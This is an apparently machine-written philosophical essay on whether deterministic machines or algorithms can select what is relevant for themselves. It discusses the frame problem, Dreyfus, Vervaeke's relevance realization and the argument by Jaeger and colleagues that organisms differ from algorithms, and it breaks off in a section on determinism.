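# Can a Deterministic Machine Decide for Itself What Matters? Relevance, Self-Maintenance and Agency

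## What the question asks

Relevance selection means picking out the things that bear on what a system should do now from everything it could take into account. A driver does this when she watches the child on the pavement and ignores the colour of the houses. Some philosophers, biologists and cognitive scientists argue that every living thing does it, down to single cells, and that no computer program can. They think this ability separates agents, which act on their own behalf, from machines. Many of them trace the difference to an organism's need to maintain itself. The debate draws on the mathematics of computation, decades of argument about early artificial intelligence (AI), and theoretical biology.

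Three simple systems serve as test cases. A household thermostat compares a room's temperature with a set point and switches the heating on or off. A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims up a sugar gradient by a method that is not much more complicated. It swims straight for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off in a new random direction. It tumbles less often while its receptors register more sugar than they did a few seconds ago, so on average it drifts toward the sugar. A robot vacuum cleans a floor until its battery falls to a certain level, then returns to its charger.

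Does a thermostat, a robot vacuum or a bacterium decide what to attend to? The thermostat seems not to, since it has only one input and so nothing to leave out. The vacuum does leave things out, because it stops changing its path for dirt when its battery is low. But an engineer chose the battery level at which this happens. The bacterium also responds to a few chemicals and ignores the rest, and no engineer chose which ones. Many people feel that this matters, but it is hard to say why, because from the outside the vacuum and the bacterium are doing much the same thing, heading for a source of energy.

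### Algorithms, determinism and two kinds of world

A deterministic system is one whose present state and inputs fix its next state uniquely. The computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, used a standard example, the finite automaton: a device with a finite number of internal states that receives signals and changes state at each tick of a clock. In simplified form the rule is

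a(t + 1) = A(a(t), s(t))

where a(t) is the state at time t, s(t) the signals arriving at that time, and A a fixed function. Given the starting state and the whole series of inputs, everything the automaton will ever do follows. McCarthy and Hayes saw at once that this raises a question about choice. A person often decides what to do by comparing the results of the different things she can do. An intelligent program, they wrote, must do the same, and must be able to show that it has those alternatives without denying that it is a deterministic machine.

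An algorithm is a finite set of exact rules that can be applied step by step without judgement. In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing made this idea precise with an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of instructions. For every combination of internal state and symbol, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A process is computable if a Turing machine can carry it out. The original model for this was a person working through a calculation by rote, the first kind of "computer", as Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They object to treating a theory of that activity as a theory of brains or of physical reality in general. They use "machine" to mean the physical implementation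 of an algorithm.

Determinism and computability are separate properties, though people often confuse them. A standard Turing machine is deterministic, but the definitions do not imply that an algorithm can reproduce every deterministic system.

Another useful distinction, between small and large worlds, comes from the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954. In a small world, someone can list all the possible states and options beforehand. Chess is a small world because it has 64 squares, a fixed set of pieces and a rulebook. In a large world nobody can make the list. John McCarthy illustrated the difference, without using Savage's terms, through the puzzle about three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a two-seat rowboat. He imagined giving it to a man who proposes walking upstream to a bridge, which the puzzle doesn't rule out. If bridges are excluded, the man suggests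 a helicopter, and after that a winged horse. When told the proper solution, he objects that the boat might leak. He is treating a small-world puzzle as part of the large world, where no list of exclusions is complete. Jaeger and colleagues hold that organisms live in large worlds and that algorithms, by definition, exist only in small ones. The argument they build on this needs separate examination, but the distinction is useful even if the argument fails.

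### Attention, relevance and mattering

People in this debate tend to confuse attention, relevance and mattering. A system attends to an input when it processes that input more than the rest. A fact is relevant to a goal if it affects whether or how the system reaches that goal. Something matters to a system if it is good or bad for the system itself.

Attention, relevance and mattering are different things. A flashing billboard draws a driver's attention but is irrelevant to her journey, while a slow puncture is highly relevant, and she may not notice it until the car starts to pull to one side. Something can also be relevant to a task without mattering to the system that performs it. In chess, the opponent's bishop is relevant to winning, and a program may spend most of its search on moves that involve it, but nothing bad happens to the program when it loses.

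Sugar plausibly does matter to the bacterium, which dies without food. It is less clear whether charge matters to the vacuum. One could call a flat battery bad for the vacuum because it stops the machine, but it does no damage, and the vacuum works again once someone recharges it. A starved bacterium falls apart, and adding sugar later won't revive it. Much of the later argument depends on whether this difference is as deep as it looks.

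Jaeger and colleagues treat the relevance of a feature as a function of the organism's goals and of how the situation helps or hinders them, which is close to the definition above. They add a further thesis that a system for which nothing is good or bad cannot pick out what is relevant for it. This makes mattering a precondition of relevance selection. The chess program seems to be a counterexample, because it sorts relevant moves from irrelevant ones very well. They have to answer that winning is the programmer's goal and that the program merely serves it. So the disagreement is about whose goal it is, and that depends on what one means by "for itself".

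### Three senses of "decide for itself"

"For itself" can mean that the selection happens inside the system, which we can call *internal selection*. A robot vacuum has it, because its own processor stops responding to dirt when the battery runs low, without anyone pressing a button. So does any program with a conditional instruction that runs one branch and skips the other. If "for itself" meant only this, the question would have been settled decades ago.

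A stronger demand, called *own standard* here, is that the standard for selecting should come from the system. The vacuum seems to fail, since its manufacturer set its battery threshold and made it respond to dirt. The bacterium seems to pass, but "come from" is ambiguous. Read historically, it rules out the bacterium too, because natural selection shaped the genes that build its receptors, and a critic can say that evolution played the same role as the engineer. The usual defence is that, whatever the origin of the receptors, sugar counts as good now because the bacterium's own chemistry would stop without it, whereas nothing in the vacuum's workings depends on clean carpets. A human infant did not choose its first standards any more than a bacterium did, so anyone who insists on the historical reading will find very few agents anywhere. The present-tense reading is more promising for defenders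 of the divide, which is why so many of them turn to self-maintenance.

Finally, "for itself" can mean that the system can revise the standard it selects by (*self-revision*). A person does this when they give up an ambition and stop noticing things that were relevant to it. The thermostat cannot do this, and a vacuum that learns the floor plan changes its route but not its standard. After a while in a sugary medium, the bacterium's receptors become less sensitive, so that it keeps responding to changes instead of saturating, but more sugar still counts as better.

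Having one's own standard and being able to revise one's standards therefore need not occur together. The bacterium, the favourite example of something with its own standard, probably cannot revise that standard within its lifetime. A program could rewrite its goals every week and still lack a standard of its own, because it does so under a higher rule that a designer supplied. An argument that organisms have one of these capacities, or that machines lack one, is therefore no evidence about the other.

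### The frame problem

The dispute grew out of a technical problem that McCarthy and Hayes ran into in 1969. They wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in formal logic, that a certain strategy would achieve its goal. In one of their examples, a person has a telephone and a phone book, and the friend he wants to call is at home and listed in the book. He looks up the number and dials. It should follow that he ends up talking to his friend, but they could not prove this because the premises did not guarantee that, after he looked up the number, he still had a telephone or his friend was still at home.

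They could repair the proof by adding premises about what looking up a number leaves unchanged. But every action would need such premises for every property it does not affect. This is the frame problem in its original, narrow form. McCarthy and Hayes, who called a changeable property a "fluent", calculated that n actions and m fluents might require mn conditions. With 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, that is 100,000 conditions, nearly all of them stating that an action leaves a fluent unchanged.

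The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the problem with two rules: after one paints an object a colour, it has that colour, and after one moves an object to a place, it is in that place. If someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden, anyone can see that it will be blue and in the garden. But in classical logic, the two rules imply only that it is in the garden, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. One has to add "frame axioms" stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position.

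Logicians instead wanted a single default assumption that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic cannot express this because it is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. A default must allow exceptions, for instance when someone moves the object into a pot of paint. So researchers developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a difficulty with this approach, the Yale shooting problem, in which somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. The obvious way to formalize the default allowed the gun to become unloaded during the wait, for no reason, and the victim to survive. Later formalisms handled this and harder cases, such as simultaneous actions and indirect effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes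 the narrow problem as more or less solved.

By then philosophers were using the name for a larger problem. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) tells a story about three robots. The first, R1, has its spare battery in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had stored this fact but had not inferred that moving the wagon would also move the bomb. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot, R2D1, labels implications as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the door, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

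R2D1 has a good test for relevance, but it has to examine every item to apply it, including the irrelevant ones. Better knowledge would not help, as Dennett showed with a variation on the story. In it, R1D1 has the exact probability of every detectable effect of its actions, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon and one of 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room. It still has to find the probability about the bomb among all the others before the bomb explodes. Dennett concluded that an intelligent system must ignore most of what it knows and work from a well-chosen portion, which it must select without going through everything.

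Hayes called this wider difficulty "the whole pudding". In a short note, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, McCarthy (1985) proposed to keep "frame problem" for the narrow version, which he considered essentially solved, and to find another name for the general one. Philosophers nevertheless now usually use the term in the wide sense. The philosopher Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems", which include brains as well as computers, think and act in ways that are sensitive to relevance as it shifts with context. Dennett had also insisted that the problem faces everyone who wants to explain thinking, and he credited AI with discovering it. He rejected the conclusion that machines cannot select what is relevant, though people cite his robot story as proof of it.

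The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did think this problem counted against AI as its founders practised it. Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, had proposed storing "frames", descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that list the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, replied that a program would first have to recognise that the situation was a birthday party. It would need another frame to pick out the facts relevant to recognising parties, and so on without end. He added that the programs of the 1960s and early 1970s had avoided this regress only because they ran in "micro-worlds" (small worlds, in Savage's terms), artificial settings in which the programmers had decided beforehand which few features could be relevant.

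Dreyfus was nearly as critical of the robots that the engineer Rodney Brooks began building at MIT in the 1980s. These robots kept no internal description of their surroundings and reacted directly to their sensors, so they had no database to update. Dreyfus called this an important advance, but complained that the robots responded only to fixed features of the environment and so "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". That is a fair description of the Roomba, the robot vacuum from iRobot, which Brooks co-founded. It also fits the bacterium well, since it has only a handful of receptor types and a single way of responding to them. Anyone who says that bacteria solve the problem of relevance while Brooks's robots dodged it therefore needs a reason other than flexibility.

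According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, traced the trouble to a different source, the lack of any advance limit on what might be relevant to a question. A robot that lifts a teacup out of a cupboard can now fill the cup, which matters if its job is to make tea. It has also uncovered part of the shelf, which matters if its job is to clean the cupboard, and moved any spoon that was in the cup. Fodor compared the robot to Hamlet, whose problem was knowing when to stop thinking. Fast lookup does not remove the difficulty, because somebody must first recognize what to look for. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after somebody has seen that those two words are the ones to search for.

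Fodor may overestimate human thinking. In *So How Does the Mind Work*, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that Fodor judges it by what the scientific community has achieved over millennia rather than by what one person's common sense achieves in an afternoon. If ordinary people also miss most of the remote connections, the gap between them and a computational model may be an illusion. This is a good objection to the claim that humans can draw on anything, but it doesn't change the fact that people usually find the few things that matter quickly, in situations nobody prepared them for.

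Some arithmetic shows why no system could manage this by brute force. Suppose that a situation has 40 features, each of which may or may not matter. The number of possible selections is 2 multiplied by itself 40 times:

2^40 = 1,099,511,627,776

or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that examined a billion selections per second would need some 18 minutes to get through them. With 60 features it would need more than 36 years, and an ordinary kitchen has more than 60 features. The frame axioms were a mild nuisance by comparison, since their number grows only as a product, mn.

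The figure of a trillion rules out only exhaustive search, and it applies only when the relevance of one feature depends on the others, as the spoon's position depends on whether it was in the cup and whether the cup moved. If a system could judge each feature separately, it would need only 40 checks. Chess programs beat every human player without examining every possible game, and a brain does not have time to step through a trillion options either. Any system that selects what is relevant in a large world, living or built, must take some kind of shortcut, but the figure does not show whether that shortcut could be an algorithm.

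### The strong claim and two weaker ones

The strong form of the claim is that no deterministic machine can select for itself what matters, and that this separates agents from machines. If "for itself" means only internal selection, the claim is plainly false. It is more interesting if the phrase means selection by the machine's own standard, with or without self-revision. Jaeger and colleagues defend a similar claim, that only organisms are true agents and that no algorithm can completely capture how they select what is relevant. But they base this on the limits of algorithms, and say that the basic agency of living things does not primarily depend on indeterminacy or randomness. Replacing "deterministic" with "algorithmic" changes the claim a great deal. If organisms turned out to be deterministic, defenders of the deterministic version would need another reason for not counting them as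 machines, while the algorithmic version might be unaffected.

People often mistake two weaker claims for the strong claim that a deterministic machine cannot decide for itself what matters. The first is that current machines do not do so, which may stop being true as machines change. Dreyfus's judgment of Brooks's robots was reasonable for devices that did not learn, but no number of such judgments can show that it is impossible for every deterministic machine.

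The second is that we cannot write down the rules for relevance. This may well be true, and it sounds close to the strong claim, but a machine can follow rules that nobody can state. McCarthy and Hayes observed in 1969 that ordinary language is not adequate to express what people know about how to recognise a particular face. That is still the case, but phones can now recognise their owners' faces because engineers had programs extract the rules from examples instead of trying to write them. McCarthy and Hayes also foresaw a similar method, in which people would simulate natural selection on a population of programs and so arrive at an intelligence without understanding it. They thought this was possible but dangerous, because designers who could not follow how their program reasoned might be unable to control it. The claim that no machine can follow rules for relevance therefore needs a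 further argument about what algorithms in general can do.

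## The argument that no algorithm can select what is relevant

The 2024 paper by Jaeger and colleagues is the fullest attempt at such an argument. It combines two older points, one about the uses of tools and one about relevance that the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke had been making for more than a decade. Neither point shows on its own that algorithms cannot select what is relevant.

### Why there may be no theory of relevance

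Attention, working memory, problem solving and recall all depend on picking out a few things and ignoring the rest. Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) called this ability relevance realization and argued, in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, that the problem of explaining it recurs throughout cognitive science. Vervaeke thinks there can be a theory of this process but not of relevance itself.

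His reason concerns the categories a science can use. In a lecture that Lesser transcribes in *15 • The Relevance Problem*, he borrows two examples from John Stuart Mill. A vet who studies some horses learns things that hold for horses she has never seen, but someone who studies a white marker learns nothing about white paper except that it is white too. There is no science of white things, even though many statements about them are true. According to Vervaeke, a category can support a science only if its members share important properties, if the kinds of thing in it don't keep changing, and if membership depends on the things themselves and not on how people treat them. Gold meets all three conditions, while events that happen on a Tuesday meet none of them.

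A pen, a knee, the air in the room and a certain day in May can all be relevant to somebody, but they have nothing else in common. The pen may be irrelevant a minute later. Things are also relevant only to someone or something, not in themselves.

This is persuasive as a description of relevant things, but it proves less than it seems to. Good chess moves share no feature visible on the board, and a good move at one turn can be a blunder at the next, yet programs find good moves. Food is not an intrinsic category either, because eucalyptus leaves feed koalas and poison most other animals, so physiologists ask what feeds a given animal. Vervaeke's argument rules out a single definition of relevance for all situations, but it doesn't rule out a procedure that takes a goal and a situation as inputs and whose answer depends on both.

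Vervaeke agrees that the selection of what is relevant can be studied. In the transcript from Petersonsphere's *Ep. 31 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, he compares his project with Darwin's. No trait makes an animal fit everywhere. A thick coat, for example, helps in the Arctic but is a burden in the desert. Darwin therefore described a process that adapts living things to whatever surroundings they have, rather than listing fit traits. Vervaeke wants a theory of relevance realization that follows the same pattern.

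### Opponent processing

He and his co-authors proposed opponent processing, in which two tendencies with opposite effects act on the same system and keep each other in check. The body controls its heart rate this way. One branch of the nervous system speeds the heart up, another slows it down, and the pulse depends on the balance between them. Jaeger and colleagues mention several such trade-offs in the selection of what is relevant, including generality against specialization and exploration against exploitation.

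To exploit is to use what one has already found, and to explore is to look for something better. Suppose a bird lands on a bush where it can eat 12 berries a minute, and that this rate drops by 2 with every minute as the bush empties. Let the bird's tendency to stay equal its current rate, which after t minutes is 12 − 2t. Let its tendency to leave grow by one unit a minute, so that it equals t. The bird flies off when the two are equal:

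12 − 2t = t, so t = 4

On a richer bush, where the rate starts at 24, the same bird stays for 8 minutes. It stays longer where there is more to eat, although neither tendency specifies how long a bird should stay. A real animal would also adjust the tendencies, for instance by leaving sooner when hawks are nearby.

Opponent processing, at least in the form this bird uses, is an algorithm that a very cheap chip could run. A listener's notes on Vervaeke's lecture *Ep. 31* include the remark that people who build AI already use such strategies. Jaeger and colleagues, including Vervaeke, accept the point. They criticize the 2012 account for treating the allocation of relevance as a simple repeated computation and for taking for granted an agent with goals of its own. The reason for thinking that no algorithm can select what is relevant must therefore come from something other than opponent processing.

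### The engine block and the coconut

Part of the argument comes from *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022), which starts from affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what surroundings offer an animal, for good or ill. A step lets an animal climb, and a locked door blocks its way. Most objects also have uses that their makers never intended. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Roli and colleagues claim that nobody can list all such uses before someone has found them, even if the number of uses is finite.

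Their main example is an engine block, the casting that holds a car's cylinders. It can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack (the bottles go into the cylinder bores), or a surface for cracking coconuts. One cannot deduce any of these uses from another. The block makes a good paperweight because it is heavy. A bag of sand would hold down paper equally well, but it would be useless for cracking coconuts.

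A classical planning program stores a list of objects with their properties and a list of actions with the conditions and effects of each. Suppose such a program has to open a coconut, and its entry for the engine block contains only "heavy" and "flat underneath", which is enough for using the block as a paperweight. The program can try every combination of its actions without finding a way to open the coconut, because nothing it stores connects the block with breaking. In the example of Roli and colleagues, it needs three more items: that the block has rigid, sharp corners, that coconuts are breakable, and that breakable things break when hit against rigid, sharp corners. The program can then deduce the solution in a few steps, but whoever added these items already had the idea of breaking the coconut on the block.

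They argue that a robot that can move about and bump into things is no better off. It might knock against the block by accident and register something hard and sharp, or it might just as easily push the block to the left. Nothing indicates that the hardness will help crack the coconut and that the new position won't. If several such steps must be combined to crack it, the robot gets no sign of progress along the way, and its success depends on luck.

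The argument holds for a planner with a fixed vocabulary, but that is the easiest case for it. Neither use of the block, as a paperweight or to crack coconuts, follows from the other, but both follow from its shape, weight and hardness. A program that stored the shape and a simulation of how solid bodies collide could try the coconut against every part of the block. It would find that the corners crack the coconut, although nobody had entered "cracks coconuts" or even "corner".

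Roli and colleagues answer proposals like this in general with an analogy to LEGO. A box of bricks allows an enormous number of constructions, but all of them combine known parts. With sticky tape and a cutter, the parts are no longer given in advance. They say a program only ever has the bricks. The collision simulator arguably has the cutter as well, because it can represent any shape that one could cut. It would still miss whatever its physics leaves out, such as the smell of old engine oil, which might put somebody off using the block as a wine rack. One can add smells to the simulation, but somebody will then think of another relevant property that it lacks.

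Formal reasoning about affordances requires much to be specified beforehand. *Towards a logic of affordances* (Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues, 2025) treats an affordance as a relation between an actor, an object and an environment, so the same stairs can afford climbing to an adult but not to a baby. One can reason with such relations once somebody has supplied the actors, objects and environments and their properties. *CreativityBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents repurpose tools, gives more mixed evidence. One of its prompts calls for six uses of a single part of an object, one normal and five for emergencies, along with the circumstances in which each would fail. So a program can now list unusual uses, but the prompt rules out any property it does not supply and any use too rare to be of practical interest.

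### The argument in five premises

Jaeger and colleagues build these points into a general argument. They do not number their premises, but one can set it out like this:

1. A system must select what is relevant before it can solve any problem.
2. The features that might be relevant in a large world form no set that anyone could list.
3. An algorithm works only inside a frame, meaning a stock of objects, properties and operations, that somebody fixed beforehand.
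4. A rule for choosing between frames needs a further frame, and so on without end.
5. Organisms do select what is relevant.

The 2024 paper concludes that organisms are not algorithms and that algorithms cannot select what is relevant as organisms do. Published replies to it are hard to find. A conference abstract, *Scaling Relevance Realization from Life to Mind*, extends the account to animals with minds but does not criticise it. The most useful answers to objections are in the 2024 paper's footnotes and in the 2022 paper on tools.

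### Relevance first, and features that nobody can list

The argument that relevance comes before problem solving starts from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 account, in which a problem consists of a starting state, a goal state and a set of operations that lead from one state to the next. Since nobody can search every sequence of operations, people rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that ignore most of the information and usually work. For example, a fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of her gaze stays constant, without considering wind or spin. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a heuristic helps only someone who has already recognised what sort of problem they face. The fielder has to see that there is a ball to catch and that she should watch the angle.

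That seems right about heuristics, but "before" is too strong. People often start with a poor idea of what matters, fail, and use what went wrong to improve it. A mechanic who finds nothing wrong with the battery or the fuel starts to think about the damp weather. The mechanic is selecting relevant features as part of solving the problem. This does little to help a critic, though, because the rest of the argument works just as well if selecting and solving happen together.

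Jaeger and colleagues' premise that nobody can list the possible features means that no finite rule generates all those that might turn out to be relevant. Having infinitely many features would not be enough to rule out an algorithm, since a one-line rule generates all the even numbers. They note that physicists use spaces with infinitely many dimensions, which a finite number of axioms define. They argue that one can divide up the same bit of the world in endlessly many valid ways, and that nobody can say ahead of time how the relevant parts will relate to one another.

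If all of this is true, it defeats a theorist who wants to list the relevant features, but a learner does not need the list, just as phones learned to recognise faces without anyone stating the rules. A learner can even pick up features that did not exist when it was built. A simple spam filter, for example, counts how often each string of letters appears in messages that people have thrown away as junk. It will start to give weight to the name of a new drug once the name appears in enough of them, even if the drug did not exist when the filter was written, so that the programmer could not have listed its name.

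A use can likewise exist before anyone notices it. *Rediscovering Affordance* (2021) cites an older term for such a use, "hidden affordance", and calls for an account of how people discover these uses, which it approaches through reinforcement learning theory. How a learner comes to notice a use is then an ordinary research question, and answering it doesn't require listing every use first.

Jaeger and colleagues would reply that the spam filter's programmer did fix the space of letter strings in advance. That is true, but their reply relies on the premise about fixed frames and no longer on the impossibility of the list.

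### Fixed code and open categories

*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) contains the bluntest version of the premise about frames, which is that an algorithm always "sees" everything in its small world, so the problem of relevance does not exist for it. In one sense this is true by definition. A program's code, memory and input format limit what it can receive, and in principle someone could list all the possible inputs.

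The list would not help much, because a program would still have to find the few patterns that bear on its task. A black-and-white picture 100 pixels wide and 100 pixels high is one of 2^10,000 possible pictures, a number with more than 3,000 digits. A program can have all 10,000 pixel values and still be unable to tell that the picture shows a dog. Dennett's robot R2D1 also had every fact it needed in its memory, but it was still sorting them when the bomb went off. The frame problem occurs even in small worlds, since it arose in formal systems for which a programmer had typed in every premise.

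One should therefore distinguish the fixed code that a machine runs from the frame of a problem, by which I mean the features and categories that the machine treats as candidates for relevance. Roli and colleagues unintentionally illustrate the difference with a number riddle. It is hard to solve by looking for an algebraic rule, because the solution is to count the closed loops in the printed digits, so that an 8 contributes two and a 6 contributes one. A program that received the digits only as numbers could never find this solution, but one that received a photograph of the page could, because the loops are there in the pixels even though no programmer defined "loop" as a category. It would still be hard for the program to discover that the loops matter, but the format of the photograph doesn't prevent it.

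Roli and colleagues considered a similar objection about deep learning, in which programs extract patterns from large bodies of data. They answer that the design of the algorithm and the training still give the program its stock of concepts "implicitly", and that designers choose the measure of success. The word "implicitly" makes the premise hard to deny, but then organisms satisfy it too. Everything a person ever sees is implicit, in the same sense, in the responses of a few types of light receptor, which don't let people see ultraviolet as bees do. Jaeger and colleagues describe how body size determines what a swimmer has to deal with. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, moves through water as if through syrup, while for a porpoise the stickiness of water hardly matters. Neither animal chose its size or its receptors. People can detect what their receptors miss by using instruments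 such as Geiger counters, but they still read the dial with their eyes, and a robot with a camera could read it as well.

### Where the regress stops

The premise about rules for choosing frames repeats Dreyfus's objection to Minsky that a program needs another frame to recognise a birthday party before it can use its birthday-party frame. If every selection had to follow from an earlier one, no system, whether brain or computer, could select anything.

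Some selections must therefore happen without an earlier selection. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that relevance realization lies outside the manipulation of symbols by rules. But a disposition that operates without anybody having selected it can also end the regress. A toad snaps at small moving things without consulting a rule about which rule to use. Programs stop the regress in the same way, because at the lowest level the processor just carries out the next instruction.

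Jaeger and colleagues come close to granting this in a footnote. They say that a programmer can give an algorithm several frames and rules for selecting among them, but that this only makes one larger frame. If so, the machine faces no endless regress, because its frames end with the largest one. The remaining objection is that the programmer supplied that frame. This concerns where the machine's final disposition came from, and gives no reason to think that an algorithm could not do the selecting.

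### Habits in bacteria and in machines

The origin of dispositions is an awkward subject for anyone who counts bacteria as agents. Jaeger and colleagues describe a bacterium's swimming responses as "evolved habits", with few alternatives, very little flexibility and no self-reflection. A bacterium can acquire new ones only by natural selection, through the successes and failures of its ancestors. Yet they hold that a bacterium that adjusts its tumbling is realizing relevance no less than a person who deliberates. Their view evidently allows an organism to realize relevance through habits that trial and error produced before it existed.

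A machine can also form habits through a long run of trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts toward the actions that earned more of it. Jaeger and colleagues argue, again in footnotes, that these habits do not count because somebody outside the program sets its target, and because words such as "reward" are only metaphors when applied to a thing that has no drive to persist. The bacterium's basic goal, to keep itself alive, is its own.

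That difference may be important, but it concerns the old question of whose goal a system serves and has no obvious connection with algorithms. It would remain even if biologists discovered that the chemistry of a bacterium follows an algorithm exactly. It would shrink if somebody built a machine that had something to lose, whether or not the machine ran a program.

The premise that organisms select what is relevant is also ambiguous, because it can mean that they improvise or only that they have useful habits. New Caledonian crows, which Roli and colleagues cite, solve problems by improvising with tools over several steps. A crow that does this has found a use that nobody had listed, which is the ability the engine block was meant to illustrate. There is good evidence for this ability in some animals but little in bacteria. Roli and colleagues say that bacteria must be able to improvise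 too, "although probably in a much more limited sense", because evolution toward complex behaviour presupposes it, but they do not describe a bacterium doing it. Bacteria do have useful habits, such as swimming toward sugar, but the robot vacuum also has useful habits.

### The comparison with Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that certain systems of mathematics must remain incomplete. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that if even mathematics cannot be completely formalized, it is unsurprising that the large world cannot be either.

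In its modern form, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system that is free of contradiction, has axioms an algorithm can list, and includes a modest amount of arithmetic with both addition and multiplication. Any such system has a sentence in its own language that it can neither prove nor disprove. These conditions are more specific than "sufficiently complicated", which is how Jaeger and colleagues describe the systems the theorem covers. Arithmetic with addition alone, for example, has a complete set of axioms, and so does elementary geometry. The theorem limits which arithmetical sentences a system that meets its conditions can prove, but not which features of a kitchen a program can pick up.

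Gödel's incompleteness is also a different kind of gap from the one Jaeger and colleagues claim. It is a fact about small worlds, since a machine can list every sentence of a formal language, including those that the system cannot settle. Jaeger and colleagues claim that the vocabulary itself will always lack something. Gödel also showed how to construct, from a system's axioms, a sentence that the system cannot settle. Nobody has a comparable method for deriving, from a program, a relevant feature that the program is bound to miss and some animal would notice. Without such a method, the comparison with Gödel makes their conclusion easier to imagine but no more likely.

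Gödel's theorem also does not show that people can do better than algorithms. The physicist Roger Penrose, whom Roli and colleagues cite on mathematical insight, has argued that it does, on the grounds that a mathematician can see that Gödel's unprovable sentence is true. The usual reply is that she can see this only if she knows that the system is consistent, meaning free of contradiction, and she could not know this about a system as complicated as a human mind. The theorem also applies only to consistent systems, so it does not cover a program that guesses and is sometimes wrong.

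*On the Compatibility Between Physics and Intelligent Organisms* identifies another gap, in the version of Penrose's argument that uses Turing's halting theorem. The theorem states that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. It concerns machines that receive all their input at the start, run, and return a result, whereas a simulated organism would keep receiving input as it ran. Anyone who wants to apply the theorem to software that reproduces human behaviour must first show how to derive from that software a program that receives all its input at the start.

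### What would tell imitation from the real thing

Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can imitate relevance realization, but they claim that no algorithm can capture all of it and that something always remains undefined. Roli and colleagues say the same about models of organisms in general. One can always extend a model to cover a behaviour it missed, but no extension completes it. On this view, a program that cracks a coconut on an engine block is not a counterexample, and neither is any other success by a machine.

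The defence is consistent, but it weakens their argument considerably. Even if every program misses some use of an engine block, there may be no use that every program misses. For each use that a person has ever found, there may be a program that could find it. People miss uses too, and no one will ever find them all. Programs and people may therefore both be incomplete, in which case incompleteness does not distinguish them. To distinguish them, Jaeger and colleagues would need to show that for every program there is something a given organism would do and the program would not. The fact that nobody can list all the features of the world does not establish that.

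People who use computation to study behaviour can also accept that their models are incomplete. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) defends Turing machines as explanations of behaviour and as a tool for testing hypotheses, but says the point is not whether organisms are, or look like, Turing machines. The claim that computational models are incomplete is a serious objection only to the view that an organism is nothing but a computation.

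It is hard to think of any behaviour that would show whether organisms do something no algorithm can. A record of everything an animal does in its lifetime, made to limited precision, is finite, so some program could reproduce it, if only by looking up each movement in a huge table. The record therefore cannot prove that the animal did something beyond all algorithms, even though such a table would explain nothing and would be useless for another animal.

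The example of the robot with the coconut has the opposite problem. Roli and colleagues say that the robot has discovered nothing if it succeeds because of information in its program, and that it is merely lucky if it succeeds by trying things out. One could say the same of a crow, which hatched with certain dispositions and then tried things out. They would answer that the crow has an insight, an act of making meaning that no algorithm performs, but they do not say how an observer could tell that the crow had one and the robot did not.

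Roli and colleagues come closest to a prediction when they discuss simulated evolution. In Avida, a computer world in which self-copying programs mutate and compete, the digital creatures have evolved to exploit new "nutrients" and to live off one another. According to Roli and colleagues, such simulations always stop gaining complexity at some point, because the creatures can use only what the designers defined as usable. A simulation that kept producing new kinds of behaviour for as long as it ran would count against this claim, although they could still reply that the results were implicit in the set-up. Simulations may also stop gaining complexity for less interesting reasons, such as small populations or an environment with little variety.

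Roli and colleagues call the difficulty of telling agency from its imitation "quite serious". They retell Douglas Hofstadter's story of a dot of red light in a San Francisco museum that seemed to dodge visitors' touch on purpose, though simple feedback controlled it. They think it is safer to attribute agency to organisms, because organisms also maintain and repair themselves and because treating them as agents explains more. They admit that nobody has yet tested these basic abilities in a laboratory, but expect that somebody will. An observer can check whether a system replaces its own worn parts. But a machine that did so would pass this test even if an algorithm controlled it, unless no algorithm can maintain itself either.

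## Whether determinism is the obstacle

Jaeger and colleagues aimed their argument at algorithms. Many people who doubt that a machine can decide anything object instead that its present state fixes what it will do next. An answer to one objection may not answer the other, because a system can be computable or deterministic without being both.

A program that flips coins is computable but not deterministic. Suppose a Turing machine has a device that supplies a random 0 or 1 on request. The machine's present state no longer determines its next one, but the machine still follows a finite table of exact rules, and an ordinary Turing machine can calculate the probability of everything it might do in a given number of steps.

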